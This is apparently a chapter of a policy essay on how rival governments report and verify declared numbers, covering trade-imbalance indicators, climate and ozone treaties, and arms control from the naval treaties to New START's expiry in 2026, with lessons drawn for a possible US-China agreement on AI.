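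China's overall external surplus shrank from about 10% of national output in 2007 to about 2% in 2011. Most of that fall came before the Paris meeting, as the financial crisis reduced demand for Chinese exports, so the indicators caused little of it. They also did not settle the dispute, and China's surplus in goods alone passed $1 trillion in 2025.

The G20 got rivals to accept a common list of indicators and a review by the same methods, which is more than the United States and China have managed on AI. But China had removed the two indicators that most directly reflected its own policy. A trade balance has many causes, so governments can blame each other for it, but a central bank's monthly purchases of foreign currency are its own decision. In talks on AI, both sides could also strike out indicators, and each would probably remove those that revealed most about its own decisions.

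## Does reporting raise effort when nothing enforces it? Climate and ozone

Countries have gone further on climate change than the G20 went on trade imbalances. Nearly all of them, including the United States and China, accepted a common method for counting greenhouse gases and agreed to publish the results. A country that emits more than it promised under the Paris Agreement faces no penalty. The treaty that protects the ozone layer also relies on national reports, but it restricts trade with countries that haven't joined and pays poorer countries to comply. Comparing the two treaties helps show how much reporting achieves by itself.

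### How a country counts its emissions

Nobody measures most of a country's emissions directly. Officials estimate them by multiplying an activity, such as burning coal, by an emission factor, which is the amount of gas that each unit of the activity releases. Suppose a power station burns a million short tons of bituminous coal in a year (a short ton, the usual American measure, is 907 kg). *Table C–1*, a list of standard values for American companies that report their emissions, puts the heat in each short ton at 24.93 million British thermal units, and the carbon dioxide (CO2) at 93.28 kg per million units. The calculation is:

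1,000,000 × 24.93 × 93.28 ≈ 2.33 billion kg, or 2.33 million tonnes of CO2

The same weight of lignite, a lower-grade coal, would give only 1.39 million tonnes. An official who knows how much coal a country burned, but not what kind, can therefore get its emissions badly wrong. Officials make similar calculations for cement works, cattle, rubbish dumps and many other sources. They convert the other gases into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming, then add everything up to get the national inventory.

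An emission factor is a counting rule, like the eight litres for each goat at the well. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, writes the guidelines for national emissions inventories. More than 250 authors, nominated by governments and international organisations, worked on the 2006 edition, and reviewers sent in over 6,000 comments, according to a primer, IPCC (2008). The guidelines settle questions that countries could otherwise argue about. Emissions from petrol count towards the country where it was sold. Emissions from fuel for international flights and shipping count towards no country's total. Countries leave CO2 from burning wood out of their energy emissions because they should already have counted the loss of trees under land use.

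### Who had to report, and who checked

Under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, rich countries had to submit an emissions inventory every year, and teams of foreign experts reviewed it. Developing countries reported much less often and faced no comparable review. According to the IPCC primer, some of the guidance that rich countries had to follow was only "encouraged" for the rest. By the time leaders met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to negotiate a new climate agreement, China had probably become the world's largest emitter, but the only official inventory it had submitted was for 1994.

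The 2015 Paris Agreement replaced this division with a common system. Every country must submit a transparency report every two years, with an inventory that follows the 2006 guidelines and an account of progress towards its own target. Experts from other countries review the report, and governments then question one another about the results in open session. A developing country can use looser rules if it lacks the staff or data to meet the full ones, and it decides for itself whether it qualifies.

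Reviewers can point out errors and gaps, but they are not allowed to judge whether a country's target is ambitious enough. They also work mainly from data the government supplies. Their review is better than a bare declaration, but it isn't verification as a nuclear inspector would understand the term.

### The quarrel over checking at Copenhagen

The United States and China had both announced targets for 2020 before the Copenhagen conference. Brookings' *The Copenhagen Incarnation of Trust but Verify* warned that a dispute over monitoring and verification could wreck a deal even if the main emitters accepted each other's targets. American negotiators wanted outsiders to be able to check what large developing countries were doing, partly because the Senate was unlikely to accept less. China replied that its cuts were voluntary, that it was paying for them itself and that foreign inspection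 would infringe its sovereignty.

On 17 December, the day before the conference was due to end, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton backed a plan to raise $100 billion a year for poorer countries by 2020. She made it conditional on transparency, and said that without it "America won't sign an agreement", according to Dialogue Earth's *Is there a middle way in Sino-American transparency*. That afternoon China's vice foreign minister, He Yafei, said China could consider exchanging information if nobody interfered with its sovereignty. The next day President Barack Obama told the conference that a deal without accountability would be "empty words on a page". Late that night he settled the text with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa.

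Under the *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), developing countries would check their own actions and report the results every two years. Other countries could then take part in "international consultations and analysis" under guidelines that respected national sovereignty. This arrangement let the United States say that outsiders would examine China's figures, while China could still say that nobody would inspect it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009) describes a closing session of nearly 13 hours after some developing countries objected to the way a small group had reached the deal. The conference took note of the accord without adopting it.

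Negotiators spent the next two years turning the phrase into a procedure, and China submitted its first report under it in January 2017. That was a seven-year wait for figures about coal and cement, which would not help anyone plan an attack. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the security cost of openness was low. China resisted anyway, which suggests that concerns about status and precedent can delay inspection even where there are few secrets to protect. Reporting data about AI systems would raise those concerns and could also expose secrets.

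### Choosing the flattering measure

China had promised to "endeavor to" cut its CO2 emissions per unit of economic output by 40–45% between 2005 and 2020, according to a World Resources Institute *Executive summary*. This measure, known as carbon intensity, suits a fast-growing country. Governments that faced slower growth or an industrial slump preferred totals, and chose their baselines with care. Here is how three of the pledges for 2020 look in other terms:

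| Country | Pledge for 2020 | The same pledge in other terms |
|---|---|---|
| China | CO2 per unit of output 40–45% below 2005 | Emissions rise by 65–80% if the economy triples |
| United States | Emissions 17% below 2005 | About 4% below 1990 |
| Russia | Emissions 15–25% below 1990 | A rise from the level of 2009 |

The figures for China come from simple arithmetic. If output triples and CO2 per unit of output (intensity) falls by 45%, emissions rise to 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 times their earlier level. China later reported that it had beaten its target, with intensity down by 48.4%, while its total emissions had risen by well over half. Russia's pledge was easy to meet because its industry had collapsed after 1990, which cut emissions by about a third.

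Each of these governments had settled on the measure that made its own effort look largest, which is a clear case of politicisation. None of them falsified anything, and there was a fair argument for each measure, since a poor country needs room to grow and the average American caused several times as much CO2 as the average Chinese person.

Governments have even more choice in how they report land use. It is hard to tell whether people caused a forest to absorb CO2, so the IPCC guidelines count all emissions and absorption on "managed land" as human-caused. A government that classes more of its growing forest as managed can report more absorption without planting any more trees. Australia gained from a different rule in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for rich countries. It could include emissions from land clearing in its 1990 baseline. Clearing was unusually high that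 year and soon fell, so Australia could meet its target while its fossil fuel emissions grew.

In September 2025 Xi announced China's first target for cutting total emissions, which are to fall to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. The move from intensity to total emissions was a concession to the critics of 2009. However, Xi did not say when emissions would peak or at what level, so the higher they climb first, the more China can emit in 2035 and still meet the target.

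### The coal that China had not counted

In 2015 China's statistics bureau revised its figures for coal use in every year since 2000. The figure for 2012 rose almost 17%, from 3.53 billion tons in the 2014 edition of its yearbook to 4.12 billion in the next, Rappler reported. The difference equaled over 70% of what the United States burned in a year.

In *Uncertainties around reductions in China’s coal use and CO2 emissions*, Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew found that China had emitted 925 million tonnes (11.2%) more CO2 in 2013 than the old statistics implied, and 7.6 billion tonnes more between 2000 and 2013. The new data came from an economic census, which in principle covers every business in industry and services. Between censuses, the authorities collect reports from large firms and only sample the smaller ones. One warning sign was that in 2012 the provinces' figures for coal added up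 to 24% more than the national figure.

It is unclear whether anyone had deliberately underreported coal use. The bureau did not explain the size of the revisions, according to both Korsbakken and colleagues and the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015). Earlier censuses had also led to revisions, nearly always upwards, so the errors were not random. But China's government probably did not intend to deceive, because it corrected its own record weeks before the Paris conference, even though the correction made China look worse. It also supplied detailed new figures to the International Energy Agency, according to the IEA's *Special data release with revisions for the People's Republic of China*.

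The emission factors were uncertain too. In the same year, *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production* reported that measured factors for Chinese coal were on average 40% below the IPCC's default values. The study concluded that other estimates of China's emissions were up to 14% too high, although critics disputed its methods. Within a few months, experts had reasons both to raise China's total by a tenth and to lower it by a similar amount.

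How much such errors matter depends on how governments use the number. The revision raised coal use by 12–14% in every year from 2005, so it barely affected the percentage change since 2005, which China's pledge was based on. But if a treaty had capped China's CO2 emissions at 8.5 billion tonnes in 2013, China would have appeared to comply under the old statistics, which put emissions at about 8.3 billion tonnes. The revised figure of about 9.2 billion would have shown, two years later, that China had exceeded the cap by 8%. An AI treaty that limited computing would have the same weakness if it relied on national statistics. A constant error would matter less in an agreement to compare trends.

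### Making a gas in order to destroy it

China's coal figures were wrong even though nobody earned money directly from the error. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, the figures were worth money. The mechanism let rich countries meet part of their targets by paying for emissions cuts in developing countries. A project earned one credit for each tonne of CO2, or the equivalent in other gases, that it kept out of the air.

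Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23. At the time, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of CO2 for carbon credits. A factory that made 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant might produce 30 tonnes of HFC-23 and could earn 30 × 11,700 = 351,000 credits by burning it. At €10 each, the credits would be worth about €3.5 million, and burning the gas cost a small fraction of that. The legal scholar Michael Wara calculated in 2007 that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant.

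The officials who ran the scheme had foreseen part of the problem, so they limited each factory's credits according to its past production and capped the share of waste gas that could earn them. Even so, the researcher Lambert Schneider studied the factories' records and found that some produced less waste gas in periods when they could not earn credits for it. Under a related scheme, factories in Russia raised their output of waste gases to record levels after the rules there became looser. The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013.

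The meters on the incinerators may have been accurate. The fault was in the baseline, a guess about how much gas the factory would have released without the scheme. If the households at the well paid each other for every litre they didn't pump, families would soon exaggerate how much they had planned to use. Similarly, an AI agreement that rewarded a country for cancelling training runs would encourage it to claim credit for runs it never intended to carry out.

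### Grading each other's pledges

The Paris Agreement avoids this danger because it doesn't pay anyone for good numbers. It relies instead on countries seeing one another's pledges and results. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested whether this is enough, using a game similar to their earlier ones about tipping points. They recruited 195 students in Magdeburg and divided them into groups of five.

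Each student had five chips worth 10 cents and fifteen worth €1, and could keep them or give them to the group. Every chip given paid 5 cents to each member. If the group gave 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each member was certain to lose €20. Above 50, each chip lowered the risk by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100. As in the earlier games with an uncertain line, giving a €1 chip returned only 45 cents to the giver, although it was worth €2.25 to the group.

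The players again proposed a group target and made pledges, but now gave their chips in two rounds. In three of the four versions of the game, they also graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). The grades came after the pledges, between the two rounds of giving, or at the end. They did not affect anyone's winnings.

Players who expected a review after the pledges or at the end proposed group targets about 13 chips higher and pledged more, but the amount they gave rose much less. Giving was highest with a review at the end. Those groups gave 19% more than groups without any review, and their average risk of disaster was 62% rather than 84%. With about ten groups in each version, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (P = 0.112). The other two forms of review made no significant difference to giving either.

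Individual free riders caused much of the harm. Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who gave five or fewer chips in the first round as a free rider. The most successful groups averaged 0.09 free riders, and the groups that made disaster certain averaged 1.66. When other players saw someone holding back, they tended to give less in the second round. Openness therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit, because figures that reassure people when a partner cooperates will discourage them when the partner doesn't.

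Review should be more effective among governments than it was among the students in Magdeburg, because governments meet every year and have reputations to protect, whereas a student's bad grade did not carry over into another game. But effort was easier to compare in the experiment, where students knew exactly what everyone had given and all pledges were in chips. Barrett and Dannenberg note that countries expressed their Paris pledges in different units, which made it hard to tell whether similar countries were offering similar effort.

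Some evidence from outside the laboratory is more encouraging, although it concerns companies. After Britain began requiring listed companies to publish their emissions in 2013, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% compared with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. In the United States, power stations that had to disclose their emissions starting in 2010 cut their CO2 per unit of electricity by about 7%. But American firms that also owned power stations outside the scheme shifted some emissions to those stations. Investors and customers can punish companies, and courts can fine them for false reports, but governments face weaker versions of these pressures.

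### Reporting under Paris in 2026

By 17 November 2026, almost two years after the deadline, governments had submitted 140 first transparency reports, and experts had finished reviewing 112. The second reports are due on 31 December. By 18 November, 167 countries had communicated new national pledges. These counts appear in the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the COP31 climate talks in Antalya, Turkey. The talks ended without agreement on a proposed "pact", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

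Participation on this scale is an achievement for a system that punishes nobody. The Center for Global Sustainability's *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework* calls the first round a solid start and finds the expert reviews constructive. Its main criticism is that the public stage of the process has attracted far less attention from governments and campaigners than its designers hoped. This is a serious weakness because public embarrassment is the only sanction available.

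The pledges remain far too small for the goal that the same governments have set. They would reduce global emissions by 6% by 2035, compared with the roughly 60% needed to limit warming to 1.5°C, according to a UN report described in Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. However, according to the draft from Antalya, some projections before Paris showed warming of more than 4°C, and full implementation of current plans would bring this down to about 2.6°C. It is hard to say how much of that change is due to the agreement. The large fall in the cost of renewable energy, which the draft also mentions, would have cut emissions in any case, and nearly every country joined at once, so there are few outsiders to compare them with.

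The United States has meanwhile stopped taking part. Trump ordered its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026, a year after formal notice. In April 2025 the government missed the deadline for its annual emissions inventory for the first time. Officials had finished the inventory, and an environmental group obtained it through a freedom of information request and published it. On 7 January 2026 Trump also ordered the country out of the Framework Convention and the IPCC, the body that writes the rules for counting emissions. Leaving the convention takes a year from formal notice, so the United States was still a party in early December 2026.

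American demands for transparency nearly caused the Copenhagen conference to fail, yet sixteen years later the United States itself stopped reporting. It lost no trade and paid no fine for doing so. China still reports, but a reporting system cannot reassure two rivals about each other when only one of them takes part.

### Why the ozone treaty was different

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set limits on CFCs, and governments later agreed to phase them out completely. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol. Production of CFCs has fallen by more than 99%, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

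The treaty had some large advantages from the start. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and one American firm, DuPont, made about a quarter. Substitutes were within reach. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mainly from avoided cancers, even if no other country made cuts. The United States was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma. This fits the suspicion of Downs and his co-authors that states easily keep promises to do what they already want to do.

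The indicator was well designed. It weights each substance by the damage it does to ozone, with CFC-11 counting as 1 and CFC-113 as 0.8. A country has to reduce the weighted total for each group of substances but can choose the cheapest way to do it. This flexibility helped win over Japan, whose electronics industry depended on CFC-113 and could keep using it for a time if other industries cut more.

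A country's consumption is its production plus imports minus exports, which customs records can help to confirm. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to countries that had not joined. If a member made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-member, its official consumption was now 100 tonnes instead of 70, so the exported 30 tonnes counted against its own allowance. Members also banned imports of CFCs from non-members, and later imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Staying out meant losing both suppliers and customers, and the loss grew as more countries joined.

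China and India wanted cheap refrigeration for their growing populations, and trade rules alone did not persuade them to join the Montreal Protocol. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after rich countries agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra cost of complying. In 1999 the fund promised China $150 million to close its CFC factories in stages, with checks on production before each payment. In 1995 Russia admitted it would miss the deadline for stopping production. The other parties restricted its CFC exports and made foreign funding conditional on a timetable, and Russia closed its factories in 2000.

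### Evidence in the air

Production of CFC-11 was supposed to end worldwide by 2010, and governments reported almost none. But the gas's concentration in the air then began to fall more slowly than it should have. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. Leaks from old refrigerators and foam could not easily explain the rise, so somebody was probably making the gas again.

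The Environmental Investigation Agency, a private campaign group, then traced its use to foam manufacturers in ten Chinese provinces, who found it cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to show that eastern China accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal sites. By the end of that year, global emissions were back to about the level of a decade earlier.

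None of this had appeared in the treaty's own reports, which recorded what governments believed or were willing to declare. Beijing may not have known what small factories in the provinces were doing. Scientists could measure the air without relying on those reports or asking anyone's permission, and their results were hard to dispute because any competent laboratory could repeat them. Air samples later exposed a problem with HFC-23 too. China and India had reported measures that should have cut global emissions of the gas by almost nine-tenths between 2014 and 2017, yet in 2018 scientists measured the highest emissions on record.

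Air monitoring has limits. Scientists took about five years to detect a new source of CFC-11 and publish the finding, and another year to locate about half of it. Monitoring stations happened to be downwind of eastern China, but many other regions had none. The delay was tolerable because ozone loss builds up slowly.

The effects of the treaty's features are hard to separate because they worked together. Self-interest and cheap substitutes probably explain most of the early cuts in rich countries. The timing of China's and India's entry suggests that money was the main reason they joined, while Russia's case suggests that money works better alongside a threat to restrict trade. Independent measurements revealed the worst known breach, though the Chinese authorities still had to act on it. The reports made all of this easier by giving governments a common account to argue over, but climate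 agreements have had reports for three decades and achieved much less.

An AI agreement could share some of these features, since few companies can build frontier models, just as few made CFCs. But the ban on trade worked because a large group of members could shut out a small group of outsiders, whereas in AI the United States and China would have to impose the penalty on each other. Washington already restricts China's access to advanced chips without offering to lift the restrictions in return for restraint, so the threat of a trade ban gives China little reason to join an agreement. A secret training run also releases no gas that a monitoring station in a neighbouring country could detect.

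## Can rivals trust each other's declared numbers? Arms control

Stored weapons also emit no gas that other governments could measure, so governments that agree to limit them usually have to start with the figures each side declares. Some of these figures have been false, and two alliances once argued over one number for thirteen years. Still, a few treaties produced counts that both sides could use to plan their forces.

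### A ton without fuel

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and Britain each agreed to limit the total weight of their battleships to 525,000 tons, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. The treaty also capped each new battleship at 35,000 tons and each new cruiser, a smaller and faster warship, at 10,000.

A ship's weight depends on what is aboard, so the treaty defined a "standard displacement", the weight of the ship ready for war with its crew, ammunition, food and drinking water, but without fuel or spare water for the boilers. Leaving out fuel suited the United States and Britain, whose ships had to cross oceans. If fuel had counted, every extra ton of oil would have meant one ton less of guns or armour.

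Each government had to tell the others the standard displacement of every new ship, along with its length, width and draught (how deep it sat in the water). No government had a right to inspect another's ships. The dimensions allowed a rough check, because a floating ship weighs as much as the water it pushes aside. Suppose a cruiser is 600 feet long and 58 feet wide, and the underwater part of its hull fills half the box formed by its length, width and draught. If it sits 20 feet deep, it displaces 600 × 58 × 20 × 0.5 = 348,000 cubic feet of seawater. At 35 cubic feet to the ton, that is about 9,900 tons, just inside the limit. At 22 feet deep, it would be about 10,900 tons. A rival who saw the ship sitting two feet lower than declared could not tell whether it was over the limit or just full of fuel.

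Several governments took advantage of this. Italy built cruisers more than 1,000 tons over the limit, and British dockyard staff discovered the excess in one of them, the *Gorizia*, when it came to Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. Under a later treaty that capped total cruiser tonnage, Japan announced 8,500 tons for its *Mogami* class, but the ships were well over 1,000 tons heavier. The American navy listed two aircraft carriers at 33,000 tons each by leaving out about 3,000 tons of protection, which it argued another clause allowed.

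Designers could also follow the treaty's wording while defeating its purpose. Carriers under 10,000 tons did not count towards a country's total, so Japan planned one, the *Ryūjō*, at 8,000. Governments ended that exemption in 1930, before the ship was finished. The original treaty also set no limit on the number of cruisers, and navies that could no longer compete in battleships began building cruisers of the maximum weight allowed.

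Even so, the treaty achieved much of what its negotiators wanted. The three largest navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of big ships, and for ten years the only new battleships anyone began were two that the treaty expressly allowed Britain. A 10% error in a cruiser's weight mattered little while everyone could count the battleships. The treaty ended because Japan wanted equality with the United States and Britain. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

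### Thirteen years over one number

NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact began negotiating in Vienna in October 1973 over cutting their troops in central Europe. By 1978 both had accepted in principle that each side should end up with 700,000 ground troops. But they never agreed on how many the Pact already had. The Pact declared 805,000 in 1976, while NATO estimated about 960,000.

| | Ground troops | Cut needed to reach 700,000 |
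|---|---|---|
| NATO, by its own count | about 790,000 | 90,000 |
| Warsaw Pact, by its own count | 805,000 | 105,000 |
| Warsaw Pact, by NATO's estimate | about 960,000 | 260,000 |

By the Pact's figures, the two alliances were nearly equal and would make similar cuts, but by NATO's figures, the Pact had to withdraw almost three times as many soldiers as NATO. If NATO accepted the Pact's baseline, the Pact could withdraw 105,000 troops, announce that it had reached the ceiling and still have about 855,000 by NATO's count. The Pact couldn't accept NATO's baseline without admitting that its own declaration was false.

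More counting could not easily settle the argument. Satellite images can show barracks and tanks, but not how many people are assigned to a regiment, and NATO was reluctant to reveal the intelligence behind its estimate. The two sides also disagreed about who counted as a soldier. Pact armies used men in uniform for construction and other work that NATO armies often gave to civilians, so part of the gap may have come from different counting rules.

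The dispute was a real obstacle, but it may also have suited the American government. The government had entered the talks partly to discourage senators who wanted to bring troops home from Europe, and it could do that just by continuing to talk. In December 1985 NATO stopped insisting on agreed figures before a first, small withdrawal and asked instead for up to 30 inspections a year, which the Pact would not accept. The talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

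### Counting tanks instead of soldiers

A month later, the same alliances began negotiating the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which they signed in Paris on 19 November 1990. This time they counted equipment. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 other armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains.

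In late 1988 NATO estimated that the Warsaw Pact had 51,500 tanks in Europe. Two months later the Pact, using different definitions, announced 59,470. The mismatch did not block a deal, largely because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had accepted deep cuts and foreign inspectors. If inspectors can count the tanks that remain, an error in the starting figure matters much less.

When the 22 signatories exchanged data in Paris, listing their equipment by unit and location, the Soviet totals were much lower than Western governments expected. In the previous two years, the Soviet army had moved more than 50,000 tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals. The treaty did not cover that territory, so the move broke no rule, but the equipment could come back by rail. The Soviet Union had also reassigned three army divisions to its naval infantry and coastal defence forces. It said their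 equipment did not count because the negotiators had agreed to leave navies out.

All the other signatories rejected that argument, and Western governments put off ratifying the treaty. On 14 June 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to make up for the naval units' equipment by cutting the same amount elsewhere. It also promised to destroy or convert 14,500 pieces of the equipment it had moved east. The detailed lists had helped expose the manoeuvre, because Western analysts knew these divisions as army units. A single national total would have hidden the change. An AI agreement that covered only some places or some owners would similarly tempt states to move things to places or owners it didn't cover.

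The parties destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of equipment by the end of 1995. It is hard to credit the treaty with all of this, because the Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, the Soviet Union broke up that December, and Soviet troops were leaving eastern Europe under separate agreements. Russia stopped sending data and receiving inspectors in December 2007. It objected that NATO members had not ratified an updated version of the treaty, which they refused to do because Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. NATO members stopped sending their own data to Russia in 2011. Russia formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, and NATO members suspended the treaty in response.

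### How the nuclear treaties checked a declaration

The nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had the most thorough checks. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the two states listed their ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 km, inspected the listed sites and had destroyed all 2,692 missiles by 1991. A limit of zero is relatively easy to check, since a single missile found anywhere is a breach. But the lists left out missiles of a banned type held by East Germany and two other Soviet allies. These came to light in 1990, and Moscow said it had transferred them before the treaty. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a new missile that broke it.

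The 1991 START treaty limited long-range weapons, and New START replaced it in February 2011. New START had three limits, and the two countries declared their totals twice a year:

| | Limit | US, Feb 2011 | Russia, Feb 2011 | US, Sept 2022 | Russia, Sept 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 | 659 | 540 |
| Warheads counted as deployed | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 | 1,420 | 1,549 |
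| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 1,124 | 865 | 800 | 759 |

The checks worked together to track missiles. For example, a Russian missile left the factory with a unique identifier, usually its serial number, which Russia entered in a shared database with the missile's location. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), a missile outside a launcher could be only at listed kinds of site, such as a storage depot, or in transit between them for no more than 30 days. If the Americans found such a missile anywhere else, Russia was in breach.

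Russia then put the missile in a silo and notified the United States that it was deployed. In the next half-yearly declaration, Russia included the missile and its warheads in the totals for the base and for the country. American inspectors could make up to ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons, and up to eight more to sites with only non-deployed ones. When they arrived at a base, the Russians gave them a list of the number of warheads on each missile there. The inspectors chose one missile only after receiving the list, and the Russians had to let them see how many warheads it carried.

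Each side used satellites to monitor the other between inspections, and both had promised not to interfere with them. Satellites could show silos, submarines and bombers, but not how many warheads a missile carried (Pifer 2010, *New START*). Inspections were therefore most useful for checking warhead counts.

Nobody ever counted all the warheads, so the system relied on the risk that an inspector would choose a missile with a false declaration. Suppose Russia had put an undeclared warhead on one in ten of its roughly 470 deployed missiles. If each of ten inspections a year picked a missile at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. At one missile in a hundred, the chance would fall to about 10%, but Russia would gain only about five extra warheads, too few to affect the balance between two arsenals of this size. Pifer, a former American diplomat,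 described the aim as detecting a "militarily significant" violation early enough to respond, which is much easier than detecting every violation.

Limiting what inspectors could see also helped manage the trade-off between transparency and security. Russia resisted sharing flight data from missile tests because it was developing two new missiles while the United States planned to keep its old ones, so Russia would have revealed more than it learned. New START called for the two sides to exchange data on no more than five tests a year.

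### Why a bomber counted as one warhead

New START counted each nuclear-armed heavy bomber as one warhead, although the Federation of American Scientists (2010) noted that American and Russian bombers could carry between 6 and 20 weapons each. In 2022, the 43 American bombers in the count added 43 to the declared total of 1,420. *The Aftermath*, also from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that the United States has up to 800 weapons available for its bombers. Counting all 800 instead of 43 would have raised the American total to nearly 2,200.

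Both sides knew the figure of one warhead per bomber was wrong, and the Congressional Research Service calls it "arbitrary". The two sides accepted it partly because neither kept nuclear weapons on its bombers day to day, so an inspector who looked inside would normally have found none. Counting zero would have left the bombers' weapons out of the warhead limit, and counting the bombs in storage would have required inspecting the storage sites, since satellites could not count them. The figure also fitted a long-standing American argument that bombers deserve lenient treatment because they are slow, have to get past air defences and can turn back after take-off, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack.

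Counting rules could also make an arsenal look too large. START assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, usually the most that anyone had tested on it. Pifer reported that by July 2009 this rule credited the United States with more than 5,900 warheads when it had deployed about 2,200, and Russia with almost 3,900 when it had deployed 2,600 or 2,700. New START instead counted the actual number of warheads on missiles. This suited the US Navy, which put different numbers of warheads on missiles of the same type, but it increased the need for inspections.

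The bomber rule drew fair criticism. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 2010 that it freed space under the limit for more warheads on fast missiles. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* doubted that the treaty would necessarily reduce deployed warheads. But the rule was stable. Satellites could count the bombers, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that the United States had learned a good deal from fifteen years of START about what Russian bombers could carry. A known error in a fixed direction is much less dangerous than one that a rival can change in secret. AI negotiators might likewise find it easier to agree on a crude fixed value for each type of chip than on its true performance.

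New START's definitions were hard to apply to new weapons. Russia accepted that the treaty covered its Avangard glide vehicle, which rides on a long-range missile. It said some of its other new systems were not covered, because they were neither missile launchers nor heavy bombers as the treaty defined them.

### When the declarations stopped

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed. On 28 February 2023, Russia notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty and stopped sending data. The dispute was mainly about the war in Ukraine. Putin had said that Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine, and that future talks must take account of the French and British arsenals. Washington called the suspension legally invalid. It withheld its own half-yearly data from March and its notifications from June, which the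 U.S. State Department (2023) called "proportionate, reversible" measures. Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's limits.

Russia last declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, so loading two more would put it over. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) stated with high confidence that Russia had made no large increase in 2024, but said it might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year. The department could not certify that Russia was complying. The report added that inspections and data would still have left some uncertainty about the exact number.

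This case shows what satellites and other national intelligence can establish without the other side's help. They were accurate enough to rule out a large build-up, but not to determine whether Russia was over a limit. If a small excess had triggered a sanction, the two governments would have had no shared evidence to settle whether it applied.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without inspections, if the United States did the same. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but he never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges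 ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

American officials wanted a treaty that included China and covered Russia's shorter-range weapons. China replied that the United States and Russia had to make cuts first. China and the United States had last held formal talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and the talks did not continue because China objected to American arms sales to Taiwan.

In autumn 2026 the two governments were also at odds over a US allegation that China had carried out a nuclear test in June 2020 with the force of ten tons of ordinary explosive. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that an American official told a UN audience in October that the 1996 test ban treaty could not be verified to its standard of zero explosive yield. CNN had reported that the two countries were discussing visits to each other's nuclear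 sites and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories, but Chinese officials denied having proposed any visits. A limit of zero works well for missiles, which are large and last for years, but a tiny underground explosion is over in an instant and may leave little evidence.

### Three presidents and a cap of 700

On 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and also held an unprecedented three-way summit with Putin. The three leaders' joint declaration (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026) has two sentences about nuclear weapons. In the first, they reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and that nobody should fight one. In the second, they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no limits and no steps towards any.

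Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for such treaties, called this "useful but woefully insufficient" in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He noted that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. One faint sign of movement was that Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it joins any talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will give up 2,000 weapons.

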